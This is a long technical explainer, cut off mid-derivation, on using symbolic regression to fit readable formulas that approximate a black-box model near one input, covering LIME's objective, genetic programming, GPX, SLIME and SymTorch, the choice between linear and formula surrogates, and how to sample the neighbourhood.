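# Symbolic regression as a local explainer: fitting readable formulas to a complex model near one point

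## What a local symbolic explanation is

A local symbolic explanation is a short, readable mathematical formula that approximates a complicated machine-learning model near one particular input. The model, f, takes d input variables and returns a number, such as a price or the probability of a disease. It is a *black-box model* if a person can query it, sending in inputs and reading the outputs, but cannot follow the computation in between. To explain f's output at one input, the *point of interest* x\*, a person queries f at many nearby inputs and uses a search program to look for a formula g whose outputs nearly match f's.

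Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva (2020), in *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models*, did this for a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees. Theirs had 2,000 trees and estimated home prices in Boston from 13 variables. Around one input the search returned

$$g(x) = \frac{x_{\text{ptratio}}^2 \; x_{\text{nox}}}{28.390}$$

where ptratio is the number of pupils per teacher in the town and nox is the concentration of nitric oxides. The other eleven variables do not appear. Around a second input the same forest yielded a different formula, in which nox had gone and two other variables had come in. Neither formula describes the forest as a whole.

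### Why a simpler model can explain one prediction

A model can be hopelessly complicated overall and still behave simply in a small region. A tutorial for the software package SymTorch, SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)*, has a clean case. A small neural network learns to separate two classes of points that lie along interleaved spirals, and it gets 99.75% of them right. No short formula for the full boundary suggests itself. Around one chosen point, though, one of the formulas that the search found is just a threshold: class 1 if the first coordinate exceeds about 5.84, class 0 otherwise. (Nearly all the sampled points there belong to class 1, which makes the job easier than it looks.)

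The threshold rule is a *local surrogate*, a simple model g that is fitted to the outputs of f in the *neighbourhood* of x\* and used as the explanation. The neighbourhood is the set of inputs around x\*, sampled or real, used to fit g. *Fidelity* is how closely g reproduces the outputs of f in that neighbourhood, not how closely it matches the true answers, such as actual prices or diagnoses. For numerical outputs, one can measure fidelity by the average squared difference between g and f, and for class labels, by the share of points on which they agree.

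Fidelity near x\* does not guarantee fidelity elsewhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a variable can matter a great deal to a model overall but hardly at all near a given input, or the other way round. A surrogate that was faithful everywhere would also be faithful near x\*, but for a complex model nobody knows how to find one that a person can still read.

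### LIME's objective

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the outputs of f, so it works on any model. They stated the task as an optimisation problem, and the formula-based methods are variations on it:

$$\xi(x^*) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \,\bigl[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_{x^*}) \,\bigr]$$

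- $G$ is the class of surrogates that the method allows, and $g$ is one candidate from it.
- $\pi_{x^*}(z)$ is the *kernel weight* of a sample $z$, a number that falls as $z$ gets further from $x^*$.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ on the samples, with near samples counting for more.
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model.
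- $\xi(x^*)$ is the candidate with the lowest total, and this is the explanation.

For the loss, Ribeiro and colleagues used a weighted sum of squared errors over the set $Z$ of samples:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_{x^*}) = \sum_{z \in Z} \pi_{x^*}(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_{x^*}(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x^*, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls. With σ = 1, a sample at distance 0.5 from x\* has weight 0.78 and a sample at distance 2 has weight 0.02, so an error at the second sample hardly affects the fit. The width therefore determines how large a region around x\* counts as local.

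In LIME's standard form, G contains only linear models, which are weighted sums of the inputs. Ω sets a hard limit on the number of inputs, since it is zero if the model uses at most K and infinite if it uses more. Finding the exact optimum is intractable even with these restrictions, so LIME approximates it. It first selects K inputs with the Lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

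The equation above omits a step. LIME usually converts z into yes-or-no features that a person can recognise, such as whether a word is present in a text or a patch is visible in an image, before applying g. For numerical tables, LIME by default divides each variable into ranges, and the coefficient then measures the effect of a value being inside its current range rather than outside it. Formula-based methods normally work on the original variables, so they are best suited to numerical tables.

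### Symbolic regression and the expression tree

In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses a form, such as y = ax + b, and the method finds the constants a and b. *Symbolic regression* searches for the form as well. The analyst supplies building blocks (the input variables, constants, and operators such as +, × or sin), and the method looks for the combination that best fits the data. To explain a model f near one point, the data are inputs from the neighbourhood of that point, paired with f's outputs.

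A program needs some way to store a formula so that it can alter one part and leave the rest intact. The usual choice is an *expression tree*, with operators at the inner nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. Ferreira and colleagues use x₀² + 0.5x₂ − 3 as their illustration. With the square spelled out as a product, the tree looks like this:

```
              −
            /   \
           +     3
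         /   \
        ×     ×
       / \   / \
     x₀  x₀ 0.5 x₂
```

Evaluating the tree from the bottom up at x₀ = 2 and x₂ = 4 gives products of 4 and 2, a sum of 6, and a result of 3. The tree has nine nodes, four operators and five leaves, and the number of nodes is the usual measure of a formula's *complexity*. If the input also has a variable x₁, the formula leaves it out, because a search can omit whatever does not help the fit.

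*Genetic programming* is the most common way to run the search. It starts with a population of random expression trees, scores each by how well it fits, and builds the next generation mainly from the better ones by changing nodes and swapping branches between trees. The fit tends to improve over many generations, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the best formula.

### From linear models to formulas

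A local symbolic explainer changes G, the set of models that LIME searches, from linear models to analytical expressions, meaning any formula that one can build from the chosen operators. The procedure is otherwise the same: pick x\*, gather inputs around it, query f, fit g to the outputs, and read g.

LIME's formulation already allowed this. Ribeiro and colleagues named decision trees and rule lists as other possible choices for G, and they warned that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if f is strongly non-linear even close to x\*. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) split the design into three modules (translation into readable features, sampling, and fitting the surrogate) and showed that each can be replaced. They also warned that a choice in one module restricts what works in the others, which applies here. Ferreira and colleagues' objective, for example,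 contains neither a kernel weight nor a complexity penalty, so locality comes entirely from where the samples lie, and simplicity is only a condition, stated in words, that the function be easy to interpret.

The wider class still includes linear models, since a weighted sum is also a formula, so the explanation need not be complicated. When Ferreira and colleagues explained a forest's prediction of diabetes progression, their search could have returned a curved expression but found a linear one, in body mass index and a blood serum measurement. The wider class is harder to search, however. Least squares finds the best coefficients of a linear model directly, while the space of formulas is so large that a program can explore only part of it.

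An explainer can use evolution without producing a symbolic explanation. The survey *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) lists both the method of Ferreira and colleagues, which evolves the formula, and LORE, which evolves the sample points and then fits an ordinary decision tree to them.

This line of work began with LIME in February 2016. That November, its three inventors proposed a different G. *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, 2016) kept the objective but replaced linear models with small programs made of arithmetic, logic and if-then-else, stored as expression trees of fewer than eight nodes. It was a position paper with a prototype, and it gave examples rather than measurements. In 2020, Ferreira and colleagues introduced the Genetic Programming Explainer (GPX), which evolves algebraic formulas on random samples around x\*.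 In 2025, Fong and Motani published SLIME (Supralocal Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which adds real data points near x\* to the random ones. Their four-page paper appeared in the companion volume of GECCO, the main conference on evolutionary computation. SymTorch came out in February 2026, and its developers had revised the paper by May. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes a package that fits formulas to neural networks, or to parts of them, using the existing search engine PySR, and that has SLIME built in.

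### Explaining a model, predicting the world, discovering a law

A formula looks the same whether it describes a trained model, a housing market or the motion of planets, so readers easily mistake a description of one for a description of another.

The Boston formula above rises with both of its variables. As a local explanation, this means only that the forest's *estimate* rises with them near one input, and one can check whether that is true by querying the forest. It doesn't mean that crowded classrooms and dirty air make homes more expensive, which is hard to believe. Ferreira and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that the formula makes it easy to see how each variable "affects housing prices", since it can show only how each variable affects the forest's output.

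Fidelity and accuracy can even pull in opposite directions. If f makes mistakes, a faithful g has to reproduce them. Tan and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and fitted a formula to its answers over the whole range of inputs rather than around one point. The correct rule is x₀x₁. The formula that came out on top was

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\,\sin x_0}\right)$$

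This formula is wrong as arithmetic, but it may describe the language model better than the correct rule does, because the extra term follows some of the model's errors. Tan and colleagues take the term as a sign of systematic error in a model that mostly multiplies correctly. The formula does not show that the network computes anything like a sine. The sine appears because it was among the available building blocks, and another oscillating function might have fit as well.

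A law of nature must meet a much harder standard than fidelity or accurate prediction, because it must hold across cases and beyond the data at hand. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Vafa and others that shows the difference between the three. Neural networks trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave force laws that differed from one sample to the next, instead of Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers could still learn from these formulas that the networks had not learned a single law.

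Symbolic regression on neural networks has recovered physical laws in other work, but under special conditions. In an earlier study that Tan and colleagues reproduce, the network's architecture already reflected the physics. One component computed the interaction between each pair of particles, and the researchers fitted formulas to that component. A formula fitted to an arbitrary model near one input cannot rely on such a structure. It may give a scientist an idea worth testing, but the test has to use data about the world.

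Even as a description of f, the formula is an approximation. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) reports the standing objection that explanations added to a model after training rarely capture its whole decision process and, as approximations, can distort it. Formulas probably make the risk of distortion worse, because an equation with constants to three decimal places looks exact.

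### The steps in order

1. Decide whether a formula is needed at all, or whether a linear explanation would do.
2. Choose the inputs around x\* and query f at each of them.
3. Run a symbolic regression on these input–output pairs to get a set of candidate formulas.
4. Pick one candidate, weighing its error against its complexity.
5. Read from the formula which variables matter near x\* and how the output of f changes with them.
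6. Test the formula on fresh points from the neighbourhood, and repeat the whole procedure to see whether a similar formula comes back.

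## When a formula is worth using instead of a linear explanation

A linear explanation is quicker to fit and easier to read than a formula. Whether a formula is still worth using depends mostly on how sharply f bends near x\* and how far from x\* the explanation has to hold.

### How the error of a linear surrogate grows

If f is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives its value at a small step h away from x\*:

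$$f(x^*+h) = f(x^*) + \nabla f(x^*)\cdot h + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^{\top} H h + \text{smaller terms}$$

The gradient ∇f(x\*) lists the slopes of f, one per variable. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries measure *curvature* (how the slope in a variable changes as that variable moves), and the other entries measure *interaction* (how the slope in one variable changes as another moves).

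The first two terms on the right form a linear surrogate, the tangent plane. Within a radius r of x\*, its error is at most ½Mr², where M is the largest second derivative of f in any direction inside that radius. Halving the radius cuts this limit to a quarter but only halves the variation in f that needs explaining, provided the gradient isn't zero. Very close to x\*, a linear explanation of a smooth model is therefore nearly perfect, and a formula can add almost nothing. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the tangent plane is faithful only in a tiny region around the input.

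LIME fits a line to samples instead of using the tangent plane. With Gaussian samples, the slope of the best line is the average slope of f over the neighbourhood. For f = x + 0.1 sin(100x) at x = 0, the tangent has slope 11 because it follows one small ripple. A line fitted to samples with standard deviation 1 has slope 1, which describes f much better at that scale. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) gives this as the reason for sampling, since a Taylor approximation can't be adjusted to the size of the neighbourhood. Even with sampling, a line can't capture a bend that runs through the whole neighbourhood.

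### Two worked examples

Take f = x₁x₂ at x\* = (2, 3), and draw both variables from independent Gaussian distributions centred there, with standard deviation s. Writing x₁ = 2 + su and x₂ = 3 + sv, where u and v are standard normal, gives

$$f = 6 + 3su + 2sv + s^2uv$$

The best linear fit is 6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3). It misses only the last term, which has variance s⁴. The total variance of f is 13s² + s⁴, so the unexplained share is s²/(13 + s²).

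| s | Typical variation in f | Typical error of the linear fit | Share of variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 14 | 9 | 41% |

At a scale of s = 0.1, there is no reason to look for a formula. At s = 3, the linear explanation misses two-fifths of the variation in f, while the three-node formula x₁x₂ matches f exactly. The model and the point are the same in both cases, so it only makes sense to ask whether a model is "locally linear" at a given scale.

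The same calculation works for any quadratic f:

$$\text{unexplained share} = \frac{\tfrac12 s^2\lVert H\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 + \tfrac12 s^2\lVert H\rVert^2}$$

where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared entries of H and ‖∇f‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. Curvature matters relative to slope, so the flattest places are where linear explanations do worst.

The extreme case is f = x² at x = 0. The gradient there is zero and the unexplained share is 100% at every s. Samples to the left pull the line down as much as samples to the right pull it up, and the best fit is a horizontal line. A reader would conclude that x does not matter, although f depends on nothing else. Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help, except in the sense that f itself then hardly varies. (This applies to a linear fit on the raw value of x. LIME's default ranges would register that leaving the current range raises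 the output, but not how fast.)

Points like this arise in ordinary use. When a model's prediction peaks at an optimum dose or temperature, the curve is flat at the peak, and a user may well ask about an input near it.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) reports the same effect of scale in an experiment on a trained neural network. The researchers drew spheres of different radii around one input and, for each radius, fitted 500 logistic regressions (linear models for class labels), each to a separate draw of points. As the radius grew, the regressions' agreement with the network tended to fall. Their coefficients also changed, so the explanation of the same prediction depended on the radius.

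### Random forests have no slope

Taylor's theorem requires derivatives, and a random forest has no useful ones. Each tree returns a constant within each region of the input space, so the forest is a sum of step functions, and its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at x\*. If the samples are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the best line explains 2/π of the variance, about 64%, whatever the value of s. Its slope is about 0.4 at s = 1 and about 4 at s = 0.1, so the variable's apparent importance depends entirely on how widely the user sampled. If the samples don't reach the nearest jump, the forest is constant over the neighbourhood and every slope is zero.

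Like a linear explanation, a smooth formula fits a single jump poorly, but a formula that contains a comparison, such as "1 if x > 5.84, else 0", fits it well. The choice of building blocks therefore matters more here than the choice between linear and symbolic. Over a wide neighbourhood, though, a forest of 2,000 trees has so many small steps that together they approximate a smooth trend, and the argument about curvature then applies to that trend.

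### Decision trees and splines

A local surrogate can be nonlinear without being an algebraic formula. A small decision tree, for example, explains the prediction at x\* with the conditions on the variables along the path to x\*'s leaf. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes a Python toolbox, compares a tree with a linear surrogate on the two-moons data, a standard test set in which two crescent-shaped classes interlock. Near the chosen point, the tree cuts off one arm of a crescent cleanly, while the straight line follows the boundary less well. This comparison is a picture of one point, not a measurement. Ferreira and colleagues scored trees against formulas on twenty data sets, and a later section covers their results.

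Decision trees suit models made of steps and readers who think in thresholds. They approximate slopes poorly. To imitate x₁x₂ around (2, 3), a tree has to use a series of flat steps, and it needs more leaves to fit more closely.

Splines are an intermediate option between a linear explanation and a formula. An adaptive regression spline is a weighted sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), each of which is flat on one side of a knot t and sloped on the other. The fitting procedure chooses the knots and can multiply hinges together to represent interactions. For f = x² at 0, a pair of hinges with its knot at zero forms a V that explains 88% of the variance, while a straight line explained none.

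In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) tested splines as local surrogates on five data sets, with three kinds of classifier and six neighbourhood widths. They measured root mean squared error, roughly the typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the model's. The spline method's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's, but the two methods also sample differently, so this figure reflects both the change of surrogate and the change of sampling. LEMON is a fairer comparison because it is a linear method that draws its samples in the same way as the spline method, and against it the average reduction was 32%.

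The paper's figures give an average reduction of about 47% for random forests, 26% for naive Bayes classifiers and 23% for neural networks. The large gain on forests fits the argument about steps, since a spline can approximate a jump with a steep ramp and a line can't. LEMON had a lower error than the spline for the neural network in two of the thirty settings, although the paper claims the spline won in all of them.

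However, percentage reductions can mislead when the error is already small. For the forest trained on the wine data, the spline cut the error by 72% at the narrowest width, but only from 0.018 to 0.005 in probability, which would change few decisions. At LIME's default width, it cut the error by 48%, from 0.124 to 0.065, which could matter.

This method produces a list of contributions, one per variable or interaction. Shrestha and colleagues obtain these by adding up the coefficients of the hinges, so the explanation doesn't show the bend, even though the bend improves the fit. To see the shape, a reader has to look at the hinges themselves. That is easy enough with two or three hinges, but with twenty, a formula would probably be easier to read, if a short one exists.

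### One formula for the whole model

If a short formula closely approximated f everywhere, we wouldn't need to fit a new one for each prediction. Several groups have looked for such a formula, often calling it a *symbolic metamodel* (a model of a model).

Evans, Xue and Zhang (2019), in *What's inside the black-box?*, used genetic programming to approximate each 200-layer network or 500-tree ensemble with a single tree. They report far simpler results than existing methods produced, at comparable fidelity. As documented in a copy of their code, joaovictortinoco's *XAI*, the search produces a set of trees that trade size against fidelity, and the program keeps only the most faithful tree.

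In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019) replace the evolutionary search with gradient descent. Their building blocks are Meijer G-functions, a family of integrals that become exponentials, logarithms, cosines and many other functions as their parameters change, so gradient descent can move smoothly from one form to another. For local explanations, they expand the finished formula as a Taylor series around x\*. The first-order terms give each variable's effect, and the second-order terms give the interactions that a linear explanation leaves out.

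In one dimension this worked well. On a rapidly oscillating Bessel function, their formula reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.999, against 0.116 for ordinary symbolic regression. They also applied the method to a model of five-year mortality in 2,000 breast cancer patients. That model ranked patients by risk better than the equation clinicians commonly use, scoring 0.833 against 0.762 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the 0.833 is the black-box model's score, not that of the formula meant to approximate it. The paper's reviewers liked the approach but, according to the summary NeurIPS (2019) published, discussed the limited evaluation and whether such formulas should be called interpretable.

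The second doubt was justified. In *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-Boxes Using Primitive Functions*, Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023) point out that a trained G-function almost never has parameters that correspond to a familiar function. They also found that Alaa and van der Schaar's version cannot represent x₁x₂x₃, and that a successor cannot represent even x₁x₂, the first worked example above. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had proposed that successor as a continuous interpretation of any continuous black box.

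Abroshan and colleagues' own method uses five ordinary families of function (cubic, exponential, sine, logarithm and a simple ratio). Genetic programming arranges them and gradient descent tunes them. When the function to be imitated was exp(−3x₀ + x₁), the result was

$$0.854\,\exp\!\left(-2.438\,\sin(1.371x_0 - 0.0318) + \frac{0.684\,x_1}{0.016x_1^2 + 0.204x_1 + 0.426}\right)$$

The method averaged an R² of 0.996 on this function, and Abroshan and colleagues count the formula as a success because it has the right outer function. But the sine and the ratio come only from the building blocks, as does the sine in the formula for the language model's multiplication.

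On a real data set about yachts, researchers fitted formulas that matched a neural network's predictions with an R² of 0.993 and a support vector machine's with an R² of 0.967. Fitting a formula to the neural network took 45 minutes on a personal computer, compared with 215 minutes for Crabbe and colleagues' method. The researchers who fitted these formulas warn that symbolic metamodels don't suit high-dimensional inputs such as images.

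A global formula with an R² of 0.99 can still be a bad local explanation. Its fit counts errors equally over the whole input space, so it may not be close to f near x\*, and even where its values are close, its slope can be wrong. The formula g = x fits the rippled function x + 0.1 sin(100x) almost perfectly over a wide range, yet it gives the slope at zero as 1 when the true slope is 11. Abroshan and colleagues used their formulas to rank the variables at individual points in three synthetic problems. The formulas did best of eight methods on one problem, but SHAP, a widely used method that divides each prediction among the variables, did better on another, in which different variables matter in different regions.

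A global formula is easiest to justify when there are few variables and many predictions to explain, because every explanation comes from the same equation and nobody has to reconcile two formulas for neighbouring inputs.

### A model that is readable from the start

All these methods are meant for cases where f has to stay in use. If it can be replaced, one can train a formula on the original data and use it to make the predictions. Fidelity is then no longer a concern, because the formula doesn't have to approximate f.

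*Symbolic vs Black-Box Explanations* (Sepioło and Ligęza, 2025) argues for using formulas found by grammatical evolution, a form of genetic programming in which the user writes a grammar of permitted expressions. One task was to tell from the coefficients a, b and c whether a quadratic equation has two, one or no real solutions. A random forest got 4–5% of cases wrong near the boundary. LIME, applied to the forest, tended to stress b, while SHAP often stressed c. Grammatical evolution returned the discriminant b² − 4ac and classified every case correctly.

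The comparison was uneven, though, because the forest had only a, b, c and the class, while the evolutionary search had data labelled with the value of the discriminant and a grammar restricted to subtraction, multiplication, powers and whole numbers up to 4. Some of the inconsistency that Sepioło and Ligęza criticise in local explanations is also correct, since a faithful local explanation should change when the slopes do. The slopes of b² − 4ac with respect to a, b and c are −4c, 2b and −4a, so b matters most at (1, 5, 1) and a matters most at (1, 1, 5).

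The second task, classifying iris flowers, is a better example of a formula's value. A person chose to multiply petal length by petal width, and the search found two cutoffs for the product, 2 and 8, that separate the three species with about 95% accuracy.

The best evidence that readable models can compete comes from Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*. Their classifier gives each class a score that is a sum of power-law terms,

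$$z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \prod_{j=1}^{d} x_j^{\beta_{k,j}}$$

and turns the scores into probabilities. With a single term, the exponents are the explanation: multiplying x_j by r multiplies the score by r to the power β_j. On eleven data sets, against five standard methods that included random forests and neural networks, it had the best F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) on four and came within one percentage point of the best on nine. The other two had extremely rare classes, and tree ensembles kept an advantage there.

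A readable equation still needs careful interpretation. One equation, for example, uses seven variables to predict whether an online shopper will buy. The largest exponent, 1.09, belongs to the value of the pages visited relative to their exit rate (how often visitors leave from them), so doubling that variable multiplies the score by about 2.1. The method rescales the variables because it needs positive inputs, so the doubling applies to the rescaled variable. Page value and exit rate also appear separately in the equation, and a shopper's behaviour can't change one of the three without changing at least one other.

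Nine out of eleven is good enough to justify trying something like this first when one can choose the model. Often that isn't possible, because the model belongs to a supplier, for example, or because a regulator wants to know why a particular model refused a particular applicant, and a new model wouldn't explain that decision. Abroshan and colleagues add that the training data may be private, while the black box can be queried as often as one likes.

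### How to decide

A rough test for curvature needs no fitting. For each variable, move it up and down by s, the distance that matters, and compute

$$f(x^* + s e_j) + f(x^* - s e_j) - 2f(x^*)$$

where e_j is a step of one unit in variable j alone. The result is zero if f is linear in that variable. For x² at 0 with s = 1 it is 2. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3) it is zero in both variables, because the product is straight along each axis and bends only when both move. To catch that, test the pairs as well:

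$$f(x^* + s e_i + s e_j) - f(x^* + s e_i) - f(x^* + s e_j) + f(x^*)$$

With s = 1 this gives 12 − 9 − 8 + 6 = 1. For 13 variables the two tests together take 105 queries, which is little work compared with an evolutionary search. On a forest, a single jump in the model's output can dominate the result, so it helps to repeat the test with a few values of s.

1. If f can be replaced, train a readable model on the original data. If it predicts about as well on fresh data, use it and stop.
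2. Decide how far the inputs may move in the question that the explanation has to answer. This sets s.
3. Fit a linear surrogate on samples at that scale and measure its error on fresh samples, in the units of f's output. If the error is too small to affect any decision, keep the linear explanation, but call a variable irrelevant only if f barely changes when it moves.
4. If the error is too large, run the curvature test. Large values for a few variables or pairs are the best case for a formula search, since a short expression may capture them.
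5. If the values jump about as s changes, plot f along the main variables. Steps call for a decision tree, or for comparisons among the formula's building blocks.
6. If there are few variables and hundreds of predictions to explain, try one global formula, and check its error around each x\* before reading anything local from it.

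## Sampling the model around the point

A formula fitted to samples of f describes f only where those samples lie. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) argues that for any local surrogate, the neighbourhood determines where the surrogate approximates the model, and therefore what the explanation means. A poorly chosen neighbourhood harms a formula more than it harms a straight line, because a formula is flexible enough to fit patterns that exist only among inputs that never occur.

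### Which output to fit

If f predicts a number, such as a price, that number is the target. If f is a classifier, the target can be the class label, the probability p of a class, or the *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)).

Some methods use the model's class labels, and others use its probabilities. Ferreira and colleagues scored GPX by how often its class matched f's. LIME fits probabilities, according to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018). Tan and colleagues fitted the probability of one class in their benchmark, while SymTorch's tutorial fits labels.

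Fitting the formula to labels loses the most information. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label, and the formula has to reproduce a sudden jump where the model may change gradually. With three or more classes, coding the labels as 0, 1 and 2 also imposes an order that may not exist. Fitting one formula per class is better, and SymTorch does this for models with several outputs.

Fitting the log-odds often gives the shortest formula, because most neural classifiers compute an unbounded score and then convert it to a probability. If p = 1/(1 + exp(−x₁x₂)), the log-odds are just x₁x₂, which takes three nodes. The formula for p takes eight, even if the search has the exponential and the reciprocal as single operators.

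However, fitting to log-odds gives weight to differences that may not matter. A rise in log-odds from 4 to 6 counts as much as a rise from 0 to 2, though the first only raises the probability from 0.982 to 0.998, while the second raises it from 0.50 to 0.88. Log-odds are also infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which a random forest returns when all its trees agree, so one has to cap the log-odds before fitting.

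A formula for the probability, by contrast, can give values below 0 or above 1. One of Tan and colleagues' formulas for credit risk adds positive multiples of several variables to 0.82, so it can exceed 1. Where p stays between about 0.2 and 0.8, the two scales are almost linearly related, and the choice hardly matters. Outside that range, probabilities are better for a reader who will act on them, and log-odds for one who wants to know what the model computes.

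### Three ways to place the samples

GPX draws m samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on x\*:

$$z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(x^*,\, s^2 I), \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

I is the identity matrix, so every variable has the same variance s² and is sampled independently. Ferreira and colleagues write this variance as σ, which is not the kernel width σ in LIME's objective. They used 1,000 equally weighted samples. They write that they measured the variance "on training data" but don't say how.

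SLIME combines two kinds of points. The first are the J real data points nearest to x\*, and the second are synthetic points from a Gaussian around x\*. Tan and colleagues state the objective as

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \left[\, \sum_{z \in Z_{\text{syn}}} \pi_{x^*}(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 \;+\; M \sum_{z \in Z_{\text{real}}} \bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 \right]$$

The synthetic points have the kernel weight π, while the real points all have the same weight M, however far they are from the point being explained. Both sums use f's output as the target rather than a recorded outcome such as the actual diagnosis.

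For numerical tables, LIME's default sampling hardly depends on x\*. Laugel and colleagues report that LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole data set. SymTorch's tutorial describes the samples as centred on the point, which does not match that default. Only the kernel weight makes the fit local, and its default width is 0.75√d, where d is the number of variables. If each variable is in units of its standard deviation, the width is 2.7 for 13 variables, and a sample two standard deviations from x\* still has a weight of 0.58. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that a width this large can't count as truly local.

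Laugel and colleagues showed the effect by using LIME to explain a random forest at three points in different parts of the two-moons data. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes, closer to the overall trend than to the nearby boundary. Narrowing the kernel raised the average local fidelity on these data from 0.89 to 0.96. On credit data it rose only from 0.67 to 0.70, and on tennis data it fell slightly. One likely reason for the weaker results is that when samples are widely spread, a narrow kernel gives few of them much weight.

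### One variance for variables in different units

GPX's single variance works only if the variables have similar scales, and Ferreira and colleagues don't mention rescaling them. In the Boston housing data, the nitric oxide concentration ranges from 0.385 to 0.871 and the property tax rate from 187 to 711. If s = 1 and x\* has a concentration of 0.54, about four-fifths of the samples have concentrations outside the range in the data, and about three in ten have negative concentrations. The tax rate is practically constant, because it typically moves by 1 and its range in the data is 524.

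A search on these samples will almost certainly leave out the tax rate, even if the forest depends on it heavily. If the tax rate were divided by 100 before training an otherwise identical forest, the same s would move it across much of its range, and the search might include it. An explanation shouldn't depend on the units of a variable.

Giving each variable its own s, for instance a fixed fraction of its standard deviation, solves this. The rescaling is needed only for drawing the noise and measuring distances. The search can use the variables in their original units, which keeps the formula readable.

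SLIME has the same problem when it selects neighbours. SymTorch's default metric is plain Euclidean distance. On unscaled Boston data, a difference of 10 in the tax rate outweighs any possible difference in nitric oxides, so the "nearest" towns would mostly be those with a similar tax rate.

### How far from the point

The question should determine how far from x\* to sample, just as it determines the choice between a line and a formula. If a patient could realistically change their body mass index by 3, samples that differ by 15 are relevant to a different question. In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) explain that too large a neighbourhood hides the detail near x\*, while too small a one makes the surrogate follow irregularities in f instead of the trend that matters.

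There may not be one right neighbourhood size. *Understanding surrogate explanations* proposes letting the user move through a range of neighbourhoods from local to global. With a formula search, a version that takes less computation is to fit at half the chosen distance, at the distance itself and at double the distance. If roughly the same expression comes back each time, it holds over the whole range. If the expression changes, the user should report the distance along with the formula.

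SLIME sets the distance through J, so the neighbourhood is small where data are dense and large where they are sparse. In their benchmark, Tan and colleagues set J to 5% of the training points, but never fewer than 10 or more than 100. The "local" neighbourhood therefore contains 10 of 142 wines (7%) in one data set, but only 100 of 39,073 people (0.3%) in a census data set.

The spread of the synthetic points depends on the spread of the neighbours, but SymTorch's tutorial is inconsistent about how. Its text gives the default variance as half the neighbours' variance, which makes the standard deviation about 0.71 times theirs. Its demonstration code halves the standard deviation instead, which makes the variance a quarter of theirs.

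The code also computes a single variance from both coordinates pooled together, so the gap between their averages increases the variance. The point in the demonstration is at about (8.2, 3.4). If its neighbours average about the same, the gap alone adds 5.8 to the variance, but it would add nothing for a point with equal coordinates. The same calculation for tax rate and nitric oxides would give the nitric oxides a standard deviation of about 100.

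These lines draw the points for the tutorial's plots and may not match the sampling inside the package. For their benchmark, Tan and colleagues describe a separate variance for each variable, estimated from the neighbours and not halved. A user who needs to know the neighbourhood can draw the samples explicitly or inspect those the package used.

### How many points

Most models always give the same output for the same input, so there is no noise to average out, and a formula search needs fewer points than it would on measured data. GPX used 1,000 synthetic points, and Tan and colleagues' benchmark used 500 plus the neighbours. The tutorial used 10,000 plus 50 neighbours, which triggered a PySR warning that fewer than 10,000 points are generally enough to find a functional form and that using more slows the search.

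The package's documented defaults go too far the other way, with J = 10, M = 1 and no synthetic points. With these settings, SLIME fits a formula to ten real points, and a formula with five or six constants can pass close to all ten without resembling f anywhere else.

### Why distance weights fail with many variables

The number of samples can mislead, because kernel weights may reduce most of them to nothing. A standard measure of how many samples really count is the *effective sample size*,

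$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where wᵢ is the weight of sample i. With N equal weights it is N, and if one weight dwarfs all the others it is close to 1.

Suppose the variables are on a common scale and each synthetic point is z = x\* + su, where u is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. With the usual kernel, its weight is

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2 \lVert u\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} e^{-r u_j^2}, \qquad r = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

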